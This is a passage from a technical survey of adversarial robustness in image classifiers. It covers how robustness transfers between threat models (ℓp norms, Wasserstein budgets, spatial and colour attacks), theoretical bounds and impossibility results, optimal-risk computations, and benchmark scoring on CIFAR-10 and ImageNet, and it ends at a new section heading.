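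The attack's loss strongly affects the accuracy measured under $W_2$. For the $\ell_\infty$ networks at 8/255, average accuracy was 57.7% under AutoAttack with a per-input budget. Under $W_2$ it was 61.3% when the attack used cross-entropy and 79.0% when it used the DLR loss. The true accuracy under $W_2$ cannot be higher than under the per-input budget, so both $W_2$ attacks failed to find the worst case. They wasted budget on images that the network already misclassified. A modified loss, ReDLR, is constant on misclassified images, so the attack does not perturb them. With ReDLR, accuracy under $W_2$ fell to 45.5%, which is 12.2 points below the per-input figure.

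Even this attack missed errors in a test where the correct result was known. For 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, the team used a slower attack to find a small change that broke each one, and set the $W_2$ budget to the root mean square of the sizes of those changes. An attacker with this budget can break all 1,000 images, but the new attack broke 934.

Le and colleagues showed that the shortfall at standard budgets is far larger. Their method first collects candidate points for each image by moving towards rival classes until the prediction changes, then bisecting back to a point just across the boundary. A linear program then divides the budget among the candidates, as in the four-input example. The table shows accuracy (%) for one ResNet-18 per dataset, with $\ell_\infty$ distance.

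| Dataset and budget | Per-input, AutoAttack | $W_2$, 2023 attack | $W_2$, 2023 attack with refined points and reallocated budget | $W_2$, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.54 | 46.71 | 31.42 | 25.19 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 27.68 | 14.52 | 8.14 | 4.09 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 25.26 | 15.26 | 8.29 | 2.65 |

On CIFAR-10, the measured gap between the per-input and the average budget grows from 8.8 points with the older attack to 30.4 points with the newer one.

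This also weakens the earlier evidence for the lower bounds under $W_2$, which was obtained with the older attack. Le and colleagues tested budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so it is not known whether the lower bounds at 1/255 and below would hold under the stronger attack.

The same caution applies to the results of Bai, He and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 networks against the 2023 attack in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. The measured gap at 8/255 fell from 14.1–18.5 points to 8.7–13.3 points. In three networks, part of this reduction came about because accuracy under the per-input attack fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Training and testing used the same kind of attack, so the improvement might be smaller under a stronger attack.

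### Bounds that hold at every budget

Le and colleagues also proved that networks can rank in opposite orders depending on whether robust risk is measured in loss or in errors. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of almost $\ln 10\approx2.30$, while a wrong one can have as little as $\ln 2\approx0.69$. A network with perfect robust accuracy can therefore have a higher robust cross-entropy than one with almost none. The two rankings are guaranteed to agree only if the loss is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each class. Among the trained CIFAR-10 networks they compared, one had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference network, at $p=1$, 2 and ∞. Choosing between networks by a first-order estimate of the loss may therefore favor the less accurate one, even if the estimate is accurate.

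*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the expansion beyond the first-order term. The added terms could account for curvature that the linear approximation misses, but the longer expansion is still an approximation for small budgets.

Chu gives upper and lower bounds that hold at any budget and do not need a smooth loss. Both start from the largest rise in loss within distance $t$ of each input. For the lower bound, every input gets the same average budget, but the attacker may use it to move only part of the input's probability, and move that part farther. The upper bound is the smallest concave curve above the function obtained by taking, at each distance $t$, the largest rise over all inputs.

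In the four-input example with $p=1$, the lower bound is $(1+1+\tfrac{0.25}{0.6}+\tfrac{0.25}{0.9})/4\approx0.67$, and the true risk is 0.78. The upper bound is 1 because it treats all four inputs as lying 0.1 from the boundary, so a single fragile input is enough to make this bound useless for 0-1 loss.

For deep networks, Chu replaces the exact curve with a looser one built up layer by layer. Under the Lipschitz bound, the loss rises by at most $\delta$ times its Lipschitz constant in the input. Chu's looser curve improves on this bound for layers whose response flattens out, such as sigmoid and tanh units, but not for linear layers, ReLU units or cross-entropy. For a plain ReLU classifier trained with cross-entropy, the result is therefore the ordinary layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound.

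## Cases in which robustness cannot carry over

The bounds so far limit the gap from above or estimate it. Other results bound it from below. Some show that at least one classifier loses its robustness under the target threat model, which rules out a guarantee for all classifiers, but others may still keep theirs. Much stronger results show that every classifier loses its robustness, so no training method can help. These results always depend on assumptions about the data.

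### A source that allows no changes

If the source attacker may submit only the clean image, so that $S(x)=\{x\}$, the source variation is zero for every network, whatever its target variation. An expansion function must map zero to zero, so it cannot bound a positive target variation. Dai and colleagues (2022) conclude in Proposition 4.6 that no expansion function exists for this source. The exception is a class of networks whose features never change, because their target variation is also zero.

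Tramèr and Boneh report two CIFAR-10 networks with similar clean accuracy but very different accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 4/255. The normally trained network fell from 95.7% on clean images to 0% under attack, a gap of 95.7 points. The adversarially trained network fell from 92.0% to 71.0%, a gap of 21.0 points.

The same reasoning applies when the source threat model allows some changes. If the source attacker can alter only the left half of a picture, a network that uses only the right half has zero source variation and may have any target variation. Low source variation therefore can't serve as evidence against a gap, although a particular network need not have one.

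### Concentric spheres

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) study the classifier with the largest possible margin under the source threat model. Their data lie on two concentric spheres, one for each class. For a given norm, the most robust boundary consists of the points equally far from both spheres in that norm.

In $\ell_2$, this boundary is a third sphere halfway between the two. If the two spheres have radii 1 and 3, the boundary has radius 2, and every data point is at distance 1 from it.

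In $\ell_\infty$, a ball is a cube. To find a point on the boundary, place a cube on top of the inner sphere, touching it at the north pole, and enlarge the cube until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then equally far from both spheres. If the space has $n$ dimensions, the radii are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the cube has half-width $\Delta$, the corners satisfy

$$(n-1)\Delta^2+(r_1+2\Delta)^2=r_2^2 .$$

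The centre lies straight above the pole at height $\Delta$, so its $\ell_2$ distance from the inner sphere is also $\Delta$. Because the cube's diagonal grows with the dimension, $\Delta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For radii 1 and 3:

| Dimensions | $\ell_2$ margin of the best $\ell_2$ boundary | $\ell_2$ margin of the best $\ell_\infty$ boundary, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.26 |
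| 784 (an MNIST image) | 1 | 0.098 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 1 | 0.050 |

The theorem concerns the smallest margin of any data point, whereas robust risk is a share of data points, and the two behave differently here. The north pole lies on a coordinate axis and has only one nonzero coordinate, while a random point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all $n$ coordinates. From the point at radius 1.5 directly outward from such a random point, an $\ell_\infty$ change of about $0.70/\sqrt n$ reaches the inner sphere, but reaching the outer one takes about $1.66/\sqrt n$. The $\ell_\infty$ boundary therefore lies farther out, at a radius of about 1.87.

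For large $n$, nearly all random points on both spheres keep an $\ell_2$ margin of at least 0.7. If the data are evenly spread, an $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.5 could cause almost none of them to be misclassified, although the smallest margin is close to zero. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell write that most of the $\ell_\infty$ boundary approaches the inner sphere, but this happens only near the axes. The example proves that the best boundaries for the two norms differ, but not that the gap in robust risk is large.

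### The early MNIST networks

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the spheres to explain a result about an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Schott and colleagues (2018) found that the network's accuracy fell to 35% under $\ell_2$ attacks and to 0% under $\ell_0$ attacks, which limit only the number of changed pixels. They described the network as overfitting to the $\ell_\infty$ metric. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree, because the network had learned exactly the robustness it was trained for. They point out that Schott and colleagues' alternative models have the same weakness. One had 80% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks but 8% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and another had 77% under $\ell_\infty$ but 39% under $\ell_2$.

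The spheres give a reason to expect some loss, but not this much. Tramèr and Boneh found a more specific cause in the first layer of such networks, which contains filters that respond only when a pixel exceeds about 0.3, the $\ell_\infty$ budget used in training. Most MNIST pixels are black (value 0), so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can't switch these filters on, but an $\ell_2$ attacker can by concentrating the budget on a few pixels.

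Gradient attacks can also miss this weakness, because the filters' gradient is zero below the threshold. A network that Tramèr and Boneh trained in the same way had 91.1% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ at radius 0.3. Under $\ell_2$ at radius 2, its accuracy was 78.1% against PGD, 14.0% against an attack that doesn't use gradients, and 11.3% against all the attacks combined. The measured gap between the two threat models is therefore 13 points with PGD alone and about 80 points with all the attacks.

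Another MNIST network, trained against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together, kept 71.7% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 56.0% under $\ell_2$ attacks. It is less accurate than the first network under $\ell_\infty$, but its accuracy is only about 16 points lower under $\ell_2$ than under $\ell_\infty$. So the collapse under $\ell_2$ seems to come from how the early networks achieved robustness, and other networks can avoid much of it.

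### Two attacks that no classifier can withstand together

For some data, no classifier can avoid the loss. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple model with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

- The strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each weak feature is drawn from a Gaussian with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ for some constant $\alpha$. One weak feature says almost nothing about the class, but together they can be very informative.

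The $\ell_\infty$ attacker has budget $2\eta$ and the $\ell_1$ attacker has budget 2. Theorem 1 states that for every classifier $f$, the average of the two robust risks is at least one half, or

$$R_\infty(f)+R_1(f)\ge 1 .$$

The proof considers one specific attack for each attacker:

1. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ towards the other class. An input from class $+1$ then has the strong feature of class $+1$ and the weak features of class $-1$.
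2. The $\ell_1$ attacker flips the strong feature. An input from class $-1$ then also has the strong feature of class $+1$ and the weak features of class $-1$.
3. The two attacked inputs follow the same distribution but have opposite labels. Whatever a classifier gains on one, it loses on the other.
4. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so the accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 1. Stronger attacks can only lower the sum.

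As an instance, take $d=10{,}000$ weak features with $\eta=0.03$, and let $p_0=0.95$. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.06. Three simple classifiers then have these accuracies:

| Classifier | Clean (%) | $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 (%) | $\ell_1$, 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0 |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Always $+1$ | 50 | 50 | 50 |

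Rearranging the theorem gives a lower bound on the gap for every classifier, $R_T-R_S\ge 1-2R_S$, with either attack as the source. A classifier with 95% accuracy under the source must lose at least 90 points under the target, and the one in the first row loses 95.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ noise and small rotations or shifts. They arrange the features on a grid and let the spatial attacker move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak ones. The average risk is then at least one half minus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N=49$. They also describe settings in which a classifier can withstand $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks separately, but no classifier can withstand an attacker who mixes them.

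The paper acknowledges that real images need not behave like this model. Its CIFAR-10 network trained against both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks had accuracies of 65.7% and 62.5%, a sum of 128%. These accuracies were estimated using attacks, so the true sum may be lower, but it would have to be 28 points lower to satisfy the theorem's limit.

### When one classifier is best for both norms

A closely related model gives the opposite result. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and variance 1 in every direction. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier against an $\ell_2$ attacker predicts the sign of $\mu\cdot x$, which is also the best classifier without an attacker. The attacker can only push each input straight towards the other class, which shortens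 the mean by the budget. The lowest possible robust risk is

$$R_2^*=\Phi\big(-(\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon_2)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varepsilon_2$ is smaller than $\|\mu\|_2$.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) prove in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that the best classifier against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker uses a shrunken mean, in which each coordinate is moved towards zero by the budget $\varepsilon_\infty$, stopping at zero. The lowest risk is $\Phi(-r)$, where $r$ is the length of the shrunken mean.

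If the nonzero coordinates of $\mu$ all have the same magnitude, shrinking changes the length of the mean but not its direction, so the same classifier is optimal for both norms. If there are $k$ such coordinates, the two optimal risks coincide when $\varepsilon_2=\sqrt k\,\varepsilon_\infty$. With equal budgets, this happens only when $k=1$. For example, 10,000 coordinates of 0.03 give a mean of length 3. An $\ell_2$ budget of 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 both shorten it to 2, so the optimal classifier has a robust risk of 2.3% under either one.

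Now add one strong coordinate of 2 to this mean, keep the $\ell_2$ budget at 1, and raise the $\ell_\infty$ budget to 0.06. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can now cancel all the weak coordinates, and the best classifiers differ:

| Classifier | Risk under $\ell_2$, 1 (%) | Risk under $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 (%) | Gap from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for $\ell_2$ (all coordinates) | 0.5 | 92.2 | +91.8 |
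| Best for $\ell_\infty$ (strong coordinate only) | 15.9 | 2.6 | −13.2 |

The first classifier fails under the target attack, but the second does reasonably well under both attacks. The optimal classifiers for the two attacks therefore differ in this model, but not every classifier has to do badly under one of them.

The crucial assumption in Tramèr and Boneh's result is that the two attackers can remove different parts of the evidence, which together make up all of it. Gaussian noise doesn't separate the two results, since Tramèr and Boneh's weak features are Gaussian too. For classes that differ by a shift of $2\mu$, their proof works whenever a change from the source set and a change from the target set can add up to $2\mu$. The $\ell_1$ attacker supplies the shift in the strong coordinate, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker supplies the shift in the weak ones.

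With equal coordinates and matching budgets, both attackers push in the same direction. Their changes add up to $2\mu$ only when each attacker alone could make the classes identical. In the example with the table, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can remove the difference between the classes in the weak coordinates, but the strong coordinate still differs by 4, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 is too small to remove that difference.

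Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove for two classes and any norm that an optimal robust classifier stays within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best clean classifier, or of order $\varepsilon$ if the clean classifier is regular enough. Optimal robust classifiers for different norms are therefore close to each other when the budget $\varepsilon$ is small. But $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is then much larger than $\varepsilon$, so one classifier could still do badly under the other's attack.

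### Counting conflicts in a dataset

A lower bound on error that holds for every classifier can become vacuous when the data distribution changes. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) discusses such a bound, proved by Shafahi and colleagues for attackers who change a limited number of input values. Suppose ten classes divide the space of all possible CIFAR-sized images evenly. The theorem then implies that every classifier has at least one class in which an attacker who may change 150 of the 3,072 values can cause errors on about 99% of the images. But if each class occupies only a cube with half the side length of the full space, its density is $2^{3072}$ and the lower bound becomes negative. Real images probably occupy a tiny part of the space, so the theorem may not rule out a robust classifier for them.

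Bhagoji and colleagues avoid such assumptions by working with an actual set of images. Two images from different classes are in conflict if their perturbation sets overlap. The attacker can turn both into the same picture, so a classifier can be right on at most one of them. If the attacker can move each image by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, conflicting images are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

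The number of conflicts can exceed the number of errors needed to resolve them, because one fragile image may conflict with many others. Suppose $a_1$ conflicts with $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, and $a_2$ conflicts with $b_3$. Accepting errors on $a_1$ and $a_2$ resolves all four conflicts. No fewer than two errors will do, because the pairs $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_3$ have no image in common and each requires at least one error. For two classes, the smallest number of errors always equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no image, and standard matching algorithms compute this number quickly.

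With more classes, pairs are not enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, also record every larger group of images from different classes whose perturbation sets share a common point. They allow the classifier to output probabilities, and write $q_v$ for the probability of the correct class that image $v$ keeps under the worst attack. The best accuracy is the solution of a linear program:

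$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v\ge 0,\quad \sum_{v\in e} q_v\le 1 \ \text{ for every conflicting group } e,$$

where $p_v$ is the weight of image $v$.

Three equally common images from three classes can have perturbation sets that overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point. The classifier can then split its probability evenly within each overlap, so every image keeps $q_v=\tfrac12$ and the optimal risk is 1/2. If all three sets share a point, the three class probabilities there add up to at most 1, and the optimal risk is 2/3. (The paper's text prints the corresponding accuracies, 1/2 and 1/3, as losses.) The best classifier that assigns a single class to each point has a risk of 2/3 in both cases.

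Conflicting groups of three or more images seldom affect the lower bound on the optimal risk at realistic budgets. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, including the 3 million conflicting groups of three images and the 10 million groups of four did not change the bound. At small budgets, an upper bound on the optimal risk nearly matches the lower bound from pairs alone, so the optimal risk is known quite precisely.

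### How far trained networks are from the optimum

For the usual image budgets, the optimal risk is zero. Bhagoji and colleagues compared two classes of CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images each, and found no unavoidable errors under $\ell_\infty$ up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. More images and all ten classes can add conflicts, but even the closest pair mentioned in the section on measurement does not conflict until the budget reaches about 34/255.

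Trained networks do far worse. On three CIFAR-10 classes, Dai and colleagues (2023) could not get the loss of an adversarially trained network much below 0.6 at an $\ell_2$ budget where the optimum was close to zero. They also list the best certified networks from a public ranking, for which the optimum on the training images is zero in every row:

| Dataset | $\ell_2$ budget | Lowest certified error |
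|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Part of the gap may come from the verifiers. More importantly, the optimum is defined on a finite set of images, which the optimal classifier may memorise. If images from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is correct everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of every training image, but it can still be wrong on new images.

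*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that this difference can be unavoidable. For any number of training examples, there are data distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust from that many examples. In the construction, one feature reveals the class, but a small perturbation can erase that feature. The other features withstand perturbations, but the rule linking them to the class is too complicated to learn from the examples. Better training may therefore be unable to reach zero robust risk even when the optimal robust risk is zero.

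### Why two optima do not bound one network's gap

Write $R_S^*$ and $R_T^*$ for the lowest risks that any classifier can reach under the source and the target. It is tempting to use $R_T^*-R_S^*$ as a lower bound on the gap, but different classifiers may attain the two optima. For a given network,

$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)=(R_T^*-R_S^*)+\big(R_T(f)-R_T^*\big)-\big(R_S(f)-R_S^*\big).$$

The last two brackets measure how far the network's risk is above each optimum. Neither can be negative, but their difference can have either sign. In the Gaussian example with one strong coordinate, the two optima differ by 2.2 points, while the gaps of the two classifiers are +91.8 and −13.2 points.

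Trained networks show the same thing. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 2 contains both the $\ell_\infty$ ball at 8/255 and the $\ell_2$ ball at 1.0. The optimal robust risk on the CIFAR-10 training images is zero at radius 2, so it is also zero for both of these threat models and for their union. Yet the ResNet-18 that Dai and colleagues (2022) trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks fell from 47.5% to 24.9% test accuracy when the attacker could also use $\ell_2$ changes up to 1.0.

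The target optimum and the network's own source risk together give a valid bound. Every network satisfies $R_T(f)\ge R_T^*$, so its gap is at least $R_T^*-R_S(f)$. If the source risk is known only through certificates, the certified error $c_S$ can replace it. For example, with a target optimum of 0.30 and a certified source error of 0.20, the gap would be at least 10 points, and computing this bound would not require running an attack.

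The best sum of the two risks can give a stronger bound. If $J$ is the smallest value of $R_S+R_T$ that any single classifier can reach, then every network satisfies

$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)\ge J-2R_S(f).$$

In the model of Tramèr and Boneh, $J=1$. On the CIFAR-10 training images, $J=0$ for the two threat models just described, because the nearest-neighbour rule in $\ell_2$ distance makes no errors under either. The conflict between perturbation sets that forces a gap in their model is therefore absent from these images at these budgets. The 22.5-point gap must have another cause, such as the training method, the architecture or the limited number of examples. For StAdv and ReColor, whose perturbation sets depend on the image, the distances between images are not enough to determine whether such conflicts exist.

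## What measured gaps show about transfer

The bounds and impossibility results allow a wide range of gaps for an ordinary trained network. Running many different attacks on the same network shows where it falls in that range. Dai and colleagues (2025) ran twelve attacks on each of two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10. One had been trained only against $\ell_2$ attacks at 0.5, the other only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255.

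Four of the attacks are $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$, StAdv and ReColor at their usual budgets. The other eight come from ImageNet-UA, a collection for testing networks on attacks they were not trained against. Gabor covers the picture with a striped noise pattern, Snow adds snowflakes, Elastic warps the picture smoothly, and JPEG changes the frequency components that the image format stores. The remaining four are Pixel, Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope.

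The table lists accuracy and the gap in robust risk, using the attack each network was trained on as the source. Neither network was trained with a regularisation penalty, which would have changed several of these figures a good deal.

| Attack | $\ell_2$-trained: accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | $\ell_\infty$-trained: accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | – | 85.5 | – |
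| StAdv | 0.8 | +69.2 | 6.3 | +44.6 |
| Pixel | 15.0 | +55.0 | 20.6 | +30.4 |
| Snow | 24.6 | +45.4 | 36.8 | +14.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 29.4 | +40.6 | 51.0 | source |
| Kaleidoscope | 30.1 | +39.9 | 39.4 | +11.5 |
| ReColor | 33.7 | +36.3 | 56.3 | −5.3 |
| Elastic | 45.1 | +24.9 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | 64.2 | +5.8 | 54.0 | −3.0 |
| Gabor | 66.9 | +3.1 | 68.9 | −18.0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 70.0 | source | 59.4 | −8.4 |
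| Wood | 70.9 | −0.8 | 64.2 | −13.3 |
| Glitch | 80.3 | −10.3 | 75.9 | −25.0 |
| All twelve (union) | 0.1 | +69.9 | 1.3 | +49.7 |

Both networks have positive and negative gaps. An accuracy of 70% under $\ell_2$ accompanies 80% under Glitch and less than 1% under StAdv, so the source accuracy alone gives very little information about accuracy under an unspecified target threat model.

The results for one network predict the order of the attacks on the other fairly well, but not the size of the damage. StAdv, Pixel and Snow do the most damage to both networks, in that order, and Glitch does the least. Across all twelve attacks, the rank correlation between the two networks is 0.95. But ReColor is 36 points worse than the source attack for one network and 5 points milder for the other. Two networks from one research group are also weak evidence for a general ordering.

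Even networks trained in nearly the same way can have quite different gaps. The network that Dai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on StAdv had the same architecture as the one in the table and was also first trained against $\ell_2$ attacks at 0.5. Before fine-tuning, its source accuracy was 69.7%, close to the table's 70.0%, but its accuracy under ReColor was 44.9% rather than 33.7%. Its gap to ReColor was therefore 25 points, compared with 36 for the network in the table. Ordinary variation between training runs may explain the difference, in which case a gap measured on one network only roughly predicts the gap on another.

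### What an average hides

The average accuracy over the twelve attacks is 44.2% for the $\ell_2$-trained network and 48.7% for the $\ell_\infty$-trained one. For the $\ell_\infty$-trained network, the gaps on the eleven attacks other than the source range from −25 to +45 points. Their average is only 2.5 points because negative gaps offset positive ones, so it is not evidence of nearly perfect transfer.

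Whether the average matters depends on how the attacker behaves. For the $\ell_\infty$-trained network, three attackers get three very different results:

- An attacker who picks one of the twelve types at random for each image leaves an expected accuracy of 48.7%.
- An attacker who has to use one type on the whole dataset picks StAdv and leaves 6.3%.
- An attacker who picks the best type for each image leaves 1.3%.

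Only the last figure is the robust accuracy for the union of the threat models. The average would be the right summary if attackers chose attacks without regard to what works, but anyone with access to the network is unlikely to do that.

StAdv accounts for most, but not all, of the low union accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, the model classified 634 correctly under StAdv but only 131 correctly whichever attack was used, so the other attacks caused errors on about four fifths of those 634. Without StAdv, the average accuracy would rise only to 52.5%, and the union accuracy still could not exceed 20.6%, the accuracy under Pixel.

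### No common scale for budgets

For a new type of attack, changing the budget alone can move the gap across nearly the whole range that the definitions permit, about −35 to +51 points for the $\ell_\infty$-trained network. The table supports the claim that StAdv at 0.05 does more damage than ReColor at 0.06, but not the broader claim that spatial changes are more dangerous than colour changes, because displaced pixels and shifted colours can't be measured on a common scale.

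The same problem affects Glitch. The $\ell_2$-trained network's accuracy under Glitch is only 11 points below its clean accuracy, either because the network is robust to this kind of change or because the budget is small.

For $\ell_p$ distances, geometry makes budgets at least partly comparable. On CIFAR-10, the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is 29% of the Euclidean length of the largest $\ell_\infty$ change at 8/255. On 224 × 224 ImageNet images, the largest change at 4/255 has a length of about 6.1, and the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0 is 49% of that. The $\ell_2$ budget is therefore larger relative to the $\ell_\infty$ budget on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. This may partly explain why the $\ell_\infty$-trained ImageNet network that Scionis and colleagues tested lost 38 points going from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_2$, while the CIFAR-10 network in the table gained 8, though the two networks also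 differ in many other ways.

### Calibrating budgets by difficulty

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types ($\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$, JPEG and elastic) on a 100-class subset of ImageNet at full resolution. To make the attacks comparable, they proposed two rules for choosing the range of budgets. At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as a normal network is on clean images. At the largest, the attack should either greatly reduce the accuracy of a network trained against it or change images enough to confuse people. To show how the choice of range can mislead, they picked mismatched ranges from their own results, which made the $\ell_1$ and elastic attacks look stronger than they were on the full range.

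Even when the ends of two attacks' budget ranges match, the budgets in between may not, since doubling the budget may matter more for one attack than for another. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that hold however the budgets are relabelled. For instance, training against elastic attacks at budgets of 4 or more generally raised accuracy under strong elastic attacks and lowered it under all the other types. This result compares different networks under the same attack, so it doesn't require converting budgets from one attack to another.

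A follow-up by the same group, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), turned the rules into a numerical score:

1. Train networks against one attack at many budgets, each double the last.
2. For each test budget, record the best accuracy that any of these networks reaches. This reference accuracy measures how hard the attack is at that budget.
3. Choose the six budgets whose reference accuracies come closest to those of the $\ell_\infty$ attack at its own six budgets.
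4. Add up the tested network's accuracies at the six budgets, divide by the sum of the reference accuracies, and multiply by 100.

A network scores 100 on an attack if it does as well as networks trained specifically against that attack. The researchers averaged the scores over six attacks that were meant to stay out of training: $\ell_1$, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. The table gives some of their results on the ImageNet subset, with budgets on the 0–255 scale.

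| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | $\ell_\infty$ score | $\ell_2$ score | Average over six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

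When the training budget rises from 8 to 16, the $\ell_\infty$ score improves by 6.5 while the unforeseen average falls by 4.7. Kang and colleagues conclude that strong $\ell_\infty$ training fits the network to $\ell_\infty$ changes at the expense of others. The last row is evidence that the fall in clean accuracy is not the only cause of the lower average, because the $\ell_2$-trained network has the lowest clean accuracy of all and the highest unforeseen average.

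The calibration makes attacks equally hard for networks trained against them, but it doesn't ensure that the attacks are equally visible. At the larger budgets the changes are obvious, and some may alter how a person would label the picture. The scale also depends on the search method. If the search for the worst elastic change is poor, the reference accuracy is too high, and step 3 selects larger elastic budgets as a result. The score then compares particular attack programs rather than sets of allowed pictures. Kang and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier paper that they weren't confident their elastic search had found the worst case.

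ImageNet-UA began with this study. The eight attacks in the CIFAR-10 table and their "medium" budgets come from a later version by Kaufmann and colleagues.

### Competitiveness and stability scores

Four years later, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to a public ranking of 16 CIFAR-10 networks. It used 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but its two scores show how hard it is to sum up many gaps in one number.

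The competitiveness ratio for a single attack is

$$100\times\frac{\text{the network's accuracy under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack}},$$

where the reference accuracy is the mean of three training runs. One version of the score averages this ratio over all the attacks, and another takes the lowest ratio. Averaging ratios is stricter on large budgets than the 2019 score. Suppose the reference accuracies at three budgets are 80%, 50% and 20%, and a network reaches 76%, 25% and 2%. Dividing the sums, as in 2019, gives 69. Averaging the three ratios of 95, 50 and 10 gives 52, because the near-total failure at the largest budget counts as much as the success at the smallest.

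The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. A reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so even the network with the best worst-case score fell to 3.3% accuracy or less under some attack, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The two rankings had different networks at the top. A network trained only against $\ell_2$ attacks at 0.5 had the second-best average, 65.44. That score may not be due entirely to transfer, because the network was larger than the ResNet-18 references and trained on a million extra synthetic images, both of which can raise the score.

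Spatial attacks were the hardest to defend against. The highest score any network reached, averaged over all attack strengths, was 38.48 for elastic attacks and 50.35 for StAdv. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues tracked networks as they trained against LPIPS attacks. The average score generally rose over the epochs, but the worst-case score fell because of elastic attacks.

The stability constant is supposed to measure how gracefully accuracy declines when an attack differs a little from those used in training, say an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.51 instead of 0.50. It rests on a difficulty $s$ for each attack, which is the error of the ResNet-18 trained against it. The constant is the largest value of

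$$\frac{|\text{accuracy under attack 1}-\text{accuracy under attack 2}|}{|s_1-s_2|}$$

over all pairs in which attack 1 belongs to the training attacks, attack 2 is any other attack, and the difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points.

Two attacks of different types can have almost the same difficulty, which makes the denominator almost zero. The published constants suggest that this happened often. One network has a constant of 5,823. Since accuracies differ by at most 100 points, the two difficulties must be within 0.02 points of each other. A difference of 58.23 points in accuracy and 0.01 points in difficulty would give this value, and 0.01 points is one test image in 10,000. Retraining the reference networks would shift the difficulties by more than that, so the constant could easily change by a factor of ten with no change in the network under test. The numerator alone, the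 largest difference in accuracy between attacks of similar difficulty, would be a more stable measure. It is also the absolute value of the robustness gap.

### From one budget to another

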